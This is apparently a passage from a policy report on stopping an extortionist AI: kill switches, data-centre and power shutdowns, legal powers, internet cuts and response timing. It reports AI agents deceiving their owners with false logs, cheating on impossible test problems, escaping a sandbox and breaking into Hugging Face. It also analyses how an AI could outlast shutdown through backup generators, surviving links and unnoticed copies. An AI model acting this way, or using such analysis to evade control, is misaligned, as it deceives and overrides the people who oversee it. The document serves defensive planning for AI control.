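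No single action stops everything. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the program's connections to other services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers and the power supply. If the developer halts the model, the program may still carry out instructions it already has. If a company cuts the program off from one service, it may find another. A cloud provider can shut down the program's server, but the program can start again elsewhere. None of these actions recalls messages already sent or reverses payments already made.

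Software companies have begun to sell tools for halting AI agents. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. Axios reports that the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. But ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

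Even a well-prepared company can cancel only the credentials it knows about. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data centre space. The licence gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, and it sends its own firm false logs to hide this activity. By the time anyone notices, there is no complete list of its access.

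The agent in this fictional scenario is already a kind of extortionist. Closing most of its accounts would be worthwhile because it would greatly reduce the money it could take. But if accomplices were waiting for its order to set off a nuclear bomb, the AI could send that order from a single working account, even if the several hundred others had been cancelled.

A company also needs to know that a request to close an account is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave up its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Criminals could use a false shutdown order to disable a rival's business or the systems monitoring for an attack. Checking the order takes time, though presumably not much if the FBI and the large cloud providers have arranged in advance how to reach each other.

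### Shutting the building

If nobody can stop the AI through its software or accounts, the data centre operator can turn off the machines. Someone in the building can unplug them without knowing any of the AI's passwords. This is the closest equivalent to police arresting someone at an address.

Colgan and colleagues list three reasons why a shutdown might not happen: the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. Unwillingness seems the least likely in a nuclear crisis, because few companies that believed the threat would want to be known for protecting a customer who was threatening to destroy a city. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal, but the judge would need evidence that the AI was in the operator's data centre.

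The operator also has to know which machines to turn off. Many companies rent space in a shared data centre, and a large AI system may use computers at several sites. If the operator can't identify the right ones, the safest way to deal with the threat is to turn off everything, but other customers may include hospitals or emergency services. California's legislature considered this problem in 2024 when it passed S.B. 1047, which would have required AI developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

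### Cutting the power

Data centres have equipment designed to keep their computers running if someone cuts off the building's electricity. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains what happens when the grid supply falters. A switch operates within a fraction of one alternating-current cycle, or less than a sixtieth of a second in the United States. Batteries take over the supply, and the generators receive a signal to start. The computers carry on without losing a transaction.

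This happened on a very large scale at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when part of a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but data centres across the area still switched to backup power. The first wave removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which set off a second wave of 1,099 megawatts about a minute later.

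PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, the most it has ever seen in such an event. Early reports had said just over 3,000. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) also gives the higher figure. Demand across PJM's whole territory fell by almost 4% in about a minute. According to preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

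They can last much longer than that. In July 2024, a similar fault in the eastern United States took about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand off the grid. Some centres had equipment that counted voltage dips and, after three in a minute, kept the building on backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. According to Power Magazine, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

The government has relied on data centres' ability to run without grid power. During a heatwave in early July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents would have more electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This did not require the computers to stop. If the government ordered a building with a rogue AI in it to be disconnected from the grid,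 the AI could also keep running on generators.

Some data centres will depend on the grid even less. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that if data centres kept growing at their present rate without drawing more power from the grid, up to 58% of their power would have to come from other sources. A utility can't switch off a plant its customer owns, so the authorities would have to stop the gas supply or go to the site.

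In most other cases too, somebody would have to go to the site to turn off the batteries and generators. But people who got that far with the operator's help could turn off the AI's machines directly and leave the rest of the building running. Cutting grid power is mainly useful if the authorities can surround a building but not enter it. The generators will stop when they run out of fuel, as long as nobody delivers more. That could take many hours, during which the AI could respond or its deadline could pass.

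A large disconnection could also disrupt the grid. On 22 July, PJM had to reduce generation quickly and took nine minutes to bring the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limits. Disconnecting one building would have a much smaller effect, and operators could prepare for a planned cut. Turning off a whole cluster of data centres because nobody knew which one held the AI would be closer to what happened in Virginia.

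PJM and federal regulators are working on standards for how data centres behave when the grid is disturbed. The planned "ride-through" rules would help the grid by keeping more data centres connected during a brief fault, but they would not give anyone a way to turn the computers off.

One proposal would avoid the problem of backup power by putting the control in the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to operate. The authorities could then stop a group of chips by refusing to renew their licences, even if the building had its own power station. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that engineers would need to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips. The Indian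 Express (2026) notes that changing chip designs could take years and warns that hackers might take control of kill switches in general. Licensing would have to be in place before an AI made threats, and it would not cover chips bought before licensing began.

### Who may lawfully order a stop

Most of the measures described so far depend on private companies, so it matters who can order them to act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American grid rules were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer. They date from a time when nothing inside a computing facility could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could have moved to other computers by then. Colgan and colleagues nevertheless think the courts are the realistic route if the companies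 refuse.

This might not delay the response to a nuclear threat. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI for their scenario because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A bomb in a city would not threaten civilisation, but the president seems very unlikely to wait for a ruling on electricity law if experts believed that the bomb was real.

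Officials usually would not know whether the threat was genuine or whether they had found the right data centre. They would know that almost all earlier threats were hoaxes. To use invented figures, they might think there was a 2% chance that the threat was genuine and a 30% chance that they had the right data centre. Somebody would have to decide, on evidence of roughly that quality, whether to shut down a business that had probably done nothing wrong. The company's lawyers would want to see an order, so clear legal authority might save hours.

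Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system: the European Union's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None of the forty covers the chips, the power supply or the servers on which an agent is deployed.

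Only three of the seven laws deal with a system that is already running. Of these, South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is the closest fit to a nuclear threat. It lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is a good reason not to. Perez doubts it would work in a real emergency because the power is spread across the government and no institution organises its use. Vietnam's law lets state agencies demand that a company suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. That would be too late for nuclear extortion unless the threat itself counted as the incident.

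The EU's AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it leaves the decision to press it to the company using the system and gives no public authority the right to do so. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, which is reasonable for a faulty product but much too long when an extortionist demands an answer within days.

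No American law on AI lets an official halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its current form in January 2027, require developers to tell an authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither specifies what the authority should do next. The closest provision to a power to stop an AI is in California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a developer to revoke a company's licence within 96 hours if the company modifies the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

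The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos because it had nothing more suitable. The controls cut off Americans too only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check nationality. If they adopt one, the next such order could leave a model running for every American customer, including one whose agent was making threats.

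Better legal authority might not be enough. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. People mostly lacked the authority to intervene in harms such as fraud and deepfakes, but mostly lacked the technical ability where the AI acted physically or as an agent. These incidents were far less serious than nuclear extortion, so they are only a rough guide to a crisis, but they suggest that an official with a valid order could find that nobody at the company knew how to carry it out.

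The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, addresses both problems. It would require developers above a certain size to have the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a suspicious pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these powers after a defined type of incident. Developers would also have to preserve the weights and the system's records, which would help investigators still looking for a bomb. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and would have to report any use of these powers within 15 days.

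The bill would have applied well to Anthropic in June. It would do less about the medium-sized firm in Colgan's scenario, which might fall below the size threshold and runs its agent in somebody else's building. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. S.B. 1047 would have gone further by also requiring some operators of computing clusters to be able to shut them down.

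Other proposals in Congress deal with different parts of the problem. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require companies to undergo a National Security Agency review and penalise those that refused. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for controlling AI agents. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House. In California, Newsom has partly come round to the idea he vetoed. On 18 September he set up an expert panel and asked it to consider a kill switch for advanced AI.

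As of early October 2026, Congress had not enacted a federal system for stopping AI. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills not passed by then will lapse. Until one passes, an American official who wants to stop an AI will have to ask the company to do it, seek a court order or use a law written for another purpose.

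## Cutting internet links

If nobody can turn off an AI's computers, the authorities could cut the links between those computers and the rest of the world. An extortionist AI would need such links to give orders to accomplices, control systems elsewhere, copy itself to other machines and make its demands. They might disconnect one site, one country or, in theory, the whole internet. A wider cut would require less knowledge of the AI's location but would disconnect more people. The table shows what the AI would still have after a successful cut at each scale.

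| What officials cut off | Contact with accomplices | Control of remote systems | Room to spread | Channel for demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | None, if the AI runs only there | None | The site's own computers | None |
| One country | Only on the AI's side of the border | Only on the AI's side of the border | Computers on the AI's side of the border | Only on the AI's side of the border |
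| The global internet | Any surviving phone, radio or satellite link | Local and private networks | Computers on the same surviving network | Any surviving phone, radio or satellite link |

Few real cuts are complete, and a partial cut can hinder an AI from copying itself much more than from sending an order. The weights of a large model might take up one terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to send over a satellite link that carries 100 megabits per second. An order to set off a bomb could be a single word. A cut that removed 99% of a network's capacity might therefore keep an AI from copying itself before a deadline but still let it give the order.

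### Disconnecting one site

Disconnecting a single building does the least damage to everyone else. The operator's staff can unplug the building's cables and look for satellite dishes and mobile connections. If they refuse, officials can turn to the carriers to cut service from outside, but the carriers would have to find every connection. The AI would keep running, and losing contact with it might trigger an attack that was set up to start if it went silent.

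Officials have to know which building to disconnect. If copies of the AI were running at three sites and investigators had found two, the copy at the third could still give the order. A government that suspected this might consider cutting off the whole country, which it could do without knowing where any of the copies were.

### Disconnecting a country

Governments often cut their own citizens off from the internet, usually during conflict or political unrest. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) reports 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record. These governments were trying to control people, not software, but their shutdowns are the best available evidence of how quickly a national cut takes effect and how much traffic still gets through.

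The internet consists of many thousands of separate networks, which belong to phone companies, cloud providers, universities and others. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver data to, and the neighbours pass this information on until every network has a route to every other. The shared rules for doing this are called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). If a network withdraws its announcements, the others lose their routes to it and it disappears from the global internet, even though its computers may still be working.

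A government can also order providers to filter traffic, dropping some data and letting the rest through. Filtering allows exceptions for chosen users. It is also harder for outsiders to detect because it does not change the public record of routes, as Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) explain in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*.

Egypt cut its internet links mainly through BGP. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, about 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible routes disappeared within 20 minutes. Dainotti and colleagues counted 176 left about an hour later. In the Los Angeles Times article *Egyptian government shuts off nearly all Internet service*, the network analyst James Cowie said, "Nobody flipped an off switch or hit a big red button." The main providers withdrew their routes one after another,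 about three minutes apart according to Scientific American, as if each had received a phone call.

Another analyst in a CircleID (2011) roundup pointed out that Egypt had relatively few cables to the outside world, and that the companies that owned them typically held strict government licences. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. The United States has far more providers and less clear authority over them, so an American shutdown would probably take longer than twenty minutes.

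One Egyptian provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online at first. By 31 January it was offline too, as Eubanks (2011) told a mailing list for network engineers. On 2 February, most routes came back within half an hour. AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, and warned that the long-term damage could be greater. The protests continued, and the shutdown may have brought more people into the streets.

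Egypt's cut didn't stop all outgoing traffic, because withdrawing a route stops data from coming in but doesn't by itself stop data from going out. Dainotti and colleagues found that some Egyptian computers infected with a worm kept sending traffic abroad after their routes had disappeared, because nobody was filtering it. In an extortion case, an AI in the same position could not converse with an accomplice overseas, but it might be able to send an order that needed no reply.

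Afghanistan's Taliban government cut the whole country off from the internet at about 5 pm on 29 September 2025. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that web traffic fell to zero nationally, about half an hour later in Kabul than in other regions. Afghan networks were announcing 604 blocks of internet addresses at the start and 197 after 20 minutes, and the number kept falling for another hour and a half. That evening, three companies still announced a total of eight small blocks through networks in Pakistan and the United States.

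For 48 hours Afghans could not use the internet, make mobile calls or send text messages. Telephone calls often travel over the same fibre-optic lines as internet traffic, especially in countries with limited infrastructure, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune. Some business owners went to the border and bought Iranian SIM cards. UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025) reports that the senior UN official in Kabul spoke over a patchy satellite video link. An accomplice with a satellite phone or a home near a border could have stayed in touch with an AI abroad.

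Iran's government probably used a different method, filtering, when it cut internet access on 8 January 2026, again during protests. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90% between 8:00 and 8:30 pm and was effectively zero by 10:15. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) infers filtering because most of Iran's older-style addresses stayed visible to the rest of the world throughout. Newer-style addresses had largely vanished more than four hours before the traffic collapsed. Cloudflare suspects that this was an early sign of the shutdown, and an AI monitoring public routing data could have noticed it too.

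Filtering let the Iranian government keep some people connected. DW reports that selected users may hold more than 50,000 "white SIM cards", which give them unrestricted access during a blackout. But in January the authorities seem to have acted too hastily to protect even these users. The shutdown also disabled the white SIM cards and the country's domestic network, and landline calls became unreliable. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, reports that access to approved services began to return only around 18 January. About 3% of the devices that IODA tests still responded during the shutdown, though this may partly be measurement error.

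Iran's communications minister estimated that the shutdown cost the wider economy about $34.5 million a day and the core of the digital economy another $3.5 million, according to CE Report's *Iran's economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown*. The government cut internet access again on 28 February, as American and Israeli strikes began. Connections started to return after 87 days, and traffic that day reached only 40% of the year's peak, according to Cloudflare, which measured both shutdowns. Some Iranians used the satellite service Starlink during the second shutdown, SBS reports, although the government had jammed it with some success in January.

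The cuts were fast in all of these countries, with most traffic stopping within about half an hour. But while taking 99% of protesters offline is enough for a government that wants to silence them, an AI with one order to give needs only one of the remaining connections. In Iran, the connections most likely to remain were those the government had deliberately exempted.

A national cut also works only if the AI is on one side of the border and what it needs is on the other. A threatened country could cut itself off from an AI abroad, but this wouldn't stop the AI from hiring people in a third country or deceiving another government. An AI inside the country could still use domestic networks unless the authorities shut those down too, as Iran did. It might also already have computers in other countries. Cloud customers routinely move between countries. Cloudflare reports that after drones struck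 Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, Amazon urged customers there to back up their data or move to other regions.

### Disconnecting the whole internet

Nobody has ever shut down the global internet. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, by Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017), describes earlier shutdowns as local and self-inflicted. A RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and that threatens humanity and the survival of the American government. One hidden bomb would be a much smaller danger. He leaves out local measures, such as disconnecting part of a network, but thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy.

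One option is to shut down the internet worldwide, as Egypt did within its own borders. A group of large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, own the internet's backbone and carry each other's traffic free of charge. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Vermeer says that for this to work against a rogue AI, the American government would have to gain control of almost all the Tier 1 providers simultaneously, and the providers would then have to act quickly. The plan would also fail if the AI could set up fast routes through smaller or private networks.

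Nobody publishes a list of the companies that run the internet's backbone, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Egypt's government only had to call a handful of companies that needed its permission to operate, but no government has that control over the global backbone. Automatic systems would probably detect the disruption and start to reverse it. Vermeer's main doubt is whether the disruption would stop the AI, because a highly capable one might easily find new routes through systems it already controlled.

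Another option is to attack the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses used to send data. Every lookup ultimately depends on 13 root servers, which twelve organisations operate using nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier approach.

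An attack on DNS would also be slow. Many servers store earlier answers, and network administrators often keep their own copies of the root file, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An extortionist's deadline could have passed by then. Vermeer's plan assumes that the United States could take control of all twelve operators at once, that the stored records couldn't keep the system going, and that the AI couldn't manage without names. He considers the last assumption particularly unrealistic, because software can save numerical addresses and use them directly. People are much worse at this, so the attack might hamper the responders more than the AI.

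The remaining option is to physically disable internet links. Networks connect to each other at internet exchange points, which are buildings where many companies link their equipment. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 cables in use or planned, but a small number of them handle a very large share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic.

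Disconnecting all of them would require near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even then, satellites and large companies' private cables would still carry data. Vermeer concludes that this would probably slow the internet without stopping it. A slower internet could help against an AI trying to send its weights to another continent, but it would make almost no difference to a short message.

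Vermeer judges that all these methods would contain the AI but not eradicate it. It would keep running wherever it already was, and people would have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Containment would be more useful against an AI that depended on growing than against one making nuclear threats. If the AI were already in the same city as its accomplices, or could reach them by radio, it would not need to spread further. Vermeer recommends that governments plan with their partners before a crisis, so that they can respond locally and nationally instead of attempting a global shutdown alone.

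He also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to produce an electromagnetic pulse. He thinks this may not be viable because the pulse's effect on computers inside buildings is very uncertain and it could do massive damage to power grids and other infrastructure. Other states could mistake the detonation for a nuclear first strike and retaliate unless they were credibly warned beforehand.

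### What the responders would lose

A government facing a nuclear threat might have to evacuate a city, search it and treat casualties, and a broad disconnection would make all three harder. The most detailed evidence comes from Afghanistan. For *Out of reach* (2025), the UN mission there (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces after the 48-hour shutdown. People could not phone the emergency services and had to walk to police checkpoints instead. One family could not contact the fire brigade when their house caught fire. The police used radios and sent messengers on motorcycles.

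Health workers blamed the shutdown for several deaths. At a district hospital in Laghman province, the ambulance had broken down when a pregnant woman arrived with severe bleeding. Staff could not call for another ambulance and waited hours for somebody to carry a message to the provincial centre. The woman survived, but her baby died. In Zabul, three children died because the hospital could not reach relatives to bring blood from the blood bank. A doctor in Badghis said that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was understaffed and could not call doctors in.

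Each of these accounts comes from a single health worker, and Afghan hospitals were under severe strain before the shutdown. Hospitals in richer countries have more staff, supplies and ambulances, though they also rely on networks for more of their work. A government planning to cut internet links could give hospitals radios and bring in extra staff. The Taliban gave the public no warning, and a government trying to surprise an AI would have a reason to do the same.

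Payments stopped too. Cash machines across Afghanistan went out of service, and almost all the banks closed. Aid workers could not get cash to pay staff or buy fuel. People with money rushed to buy rice, flour and oil, and shopkeepers who normally gave credit refused it. Dawn (2025) reported that every flight from Kabul on the day after the cut was cancelled. During a nuclear threat, families would find it especially hard to leave a city if they could not buy fuel or find out which roads were open.

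The economic cost would be much greater in a richer country. The Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives a 2016 estimate of $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected economy. For about 340 million Americans, that would be roughly $800 million a day, which is probably too low now because businesses do more online than in 2016. A nuclear explosion in a city would cost vastly more, so money alone would not rule out a short shutdown if the threat were real. Hospital deaths are a stronger objection, because a national shutdown would almost certainly cause some, while the bomb, judging by every earlier threat, would probably not exist.

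Cutting internet links would also hinder the investigation. A search for a nuclear device would depend on quick advice from distant weapons laboratories, as the FBI had at Wilmington, and on tips from the public and records held by cloud companies. Cutting the AI's channel for demands would also stop new messages that might contain clues and prevent the government from negotiating to gain time.

Exemptions could reduce the harm. During the regional shutdowns earlier in September 2025, the Taliban restored connections in some provinces for banks, government offices and the UN, UNAMA reports. But somebody has to prepare and test a list of exemptions in advance, as Iran's rushed shutdown showed. The AI might also use any exempted connection. Colgan and colleagues describe a fictional agent that had broken into hospitals and utilities, which would be near the top of any exemption list.

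Cutting internet links could also interfere with communication between nuclear states. Emergency lines between capitals might survive, but a cut could disrupt the commercial networks that military command increasingly uses. If the AI were using fabricated evidence to push two countries into war, a cut would block new fabrications, but it would also block public corrections of earlier ones. Officials would have fewer ways to check what they had heard, just when they most needed to.

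Other governments might also misread the cut. Iran shut down its internet during its war with Israel in June 2025 and again when American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, so a rival could reasonably associate a sudden national blackout with war. Afghans had no official explanation for their blackout, and rumours spread that American forces had landed at Bagram airport or that there had been a coup. One journalist told UNAMA that some members of the Taliban authorities had tried to flee. A nuclear-armed government planning to cut itself off would need to tell its rivals first, over links that the cut would not affect, and say when it expected to reconnect.

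## Whether a shutdown could finish before the AI acts

Stopping an AI may be the shortest part of the response to a threat. OpenAI can halt a job within 35 seconds of an order, which seems fast enough to satisfy premise 3, but a company may not know that it needs to give the order. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company did not find out until a week after the break-in had ended.

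### The stages of a response

A response begins when somebody notices that something is wrong. Investigators then have to work out which AI system is responsible and who owns it, and find the buildings and machines it is running on. Someone with the power to order a shutdown has to do so, and staff have to carry it out. These stages can overlap. For example, lawyers can draft an order while investigators are still looking for the machines.

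When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, it already knew which model to stop and which company ran it, but authorising and carrying out the withdrawal still took most of a day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government set its 90-minute deadline in a phone call at 1 pm. Users may have kept access until about 10 pm, four and a half hours after the written order. Officials had waited about 75 minutes to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, according to a Politico story relayed by Digital Today. A company that believed a city was in danger would presumably move faster.

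### Exposed time

An AI may not know that people are looking for it. Investigators could spend three weeks tracing it without adding to the danger if they kept their work secret and the AI's deadline was more than three weeks away. The danger comes during the exposed time, the part of a shutdown when the AI could notice it and respond. Exposed time starts with the first sign the AI could detect, such as a lost connection or a password that stops working, and ends when the last instance able to carry out the threat has stopped.

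A shutdown therefore has to meet two time limits. Let *T* be the total length of the response and *D* the time left before the AI's deadline. Let *E* be the exposed time and *A* the time the AI needs to carry out its threat once it decides to. The shutdown is sure to finish in time if

*T* < *D* and *E* < *A*.

The second condition is strict because it allows for an AI that notices as early as possible and responds at once. If the AI notices late or never, a shutdown can succeed even if *E* is longer than *A*.

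*D* will often be much longer than *A*. An extortionist who carries out a threat has nothing left to bargain with, so an AI that wants concessions has a reason to wait until its deadline. It may lose that reason if it learns that it is about to be stopped.

This makes secrecy more valuable than overall speed. Suppose one government traces an AI in secret for three weeks and then stops it in ten seconds, while another announces its plan on television and stops the AI two hours later. The second response is about 250 times as fast overall, but it gives the AI two hours to act instead of ten seconds.

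An AI that runs in several places has more time to react to a shutdown. If officials cut off one site at noon and another at 12:40, instances at the second site have 40 minutes to notice that the first has stopped responding. Officials can shorten this time by finding every site before cutting any off, even if that adds days to the search.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an OpenAI test of how well the company's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The test used problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. The agents should have had no access to the open internet or to each other.

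The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with the research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Many of the agents had received impossible problems and looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part.

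These figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

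In these cases OpenAI had detected the activity and knew which test was responsible, but no one there both understood how serious it was and had clear responsibility for stopping it. The company accepts that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face had to respond to agents that worked through the night and over a weekend. It recovered about 17,600 of their actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. The agents reached Hugging Face's own systems early on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours after first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level access across several groups of its computers.

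Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When it cut the agents' access on 13 July, the attack was already winding down, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that serious alerts would now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response somewhat.

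The number of actions also slowed the investigation. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, said that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful ones. It used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days, but only after an unexpected delay. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

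When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an AI was responsible but not which one. The agents had worked through a computer belonging to another company's customer, so tracing the attack to that machine would not have led directly to OpenAI. Cutting off the agents' access protected Hugging Face but did not stop the tests at OpenAI.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. After the alert, agents extended their control over OpenAI's research computers, and at 17:34 they solved one of the ExploitGym test problems. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37.

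On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. From this, OpenAI realised that both companies were probably investigating the same incident, and it publicly named its own models the next day.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents entering Hugging Face's systems to Hugging Face cutting them off | More than two days |
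| From Hugging Face's public disclosure to OpenAI tracing the attack to its own agents | Four days |
| From the end of the attack to OpenAI tracing it | Seven days |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to the first attempt to stop the tests | About five and a half hours |
| From that attempt to OpenAI shutting down the last version it found of the models involved | Ten days |

A shutdown can miss a running model even when one company owns all the computers and has every reason to be thorough. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but six days later it found another little-used version still running. If one of those models had been making a live nuclear threat, the overlooked version might have been able to carry it out.

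Nobody at either company thought lives were at stake, and a nuclear threat would have brought in far more people. OpenAI's newer halt system would make the shutdown itself faster, but most of July's delay came from attribution. That might have been much quicker if the two companies had compared their records earlier, since it took about a day once OpenAI had a reason to look.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. An internal research model did most of the rest. If investigators had identified GPT-5.6 Sol first and looked no further, most of the agents would have kept going.

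### Deciding without attribution

Officials may not know what to do until they know who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used to test this. RAND ran it four times, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players, who included former senior officials, serving officials and policy analysts, played the president's national security advisers at a two-hour meeting.

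In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who carried it out. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and have spread through computer systems around the world.

Players in every run tried to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses conflicted, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might want China in a coalition against them. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

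A nuclear threat that appeared to come from an AI would present a similar choice, because a hostile government could be using the AI as a disguise, and accusing the wrong country could start a war.

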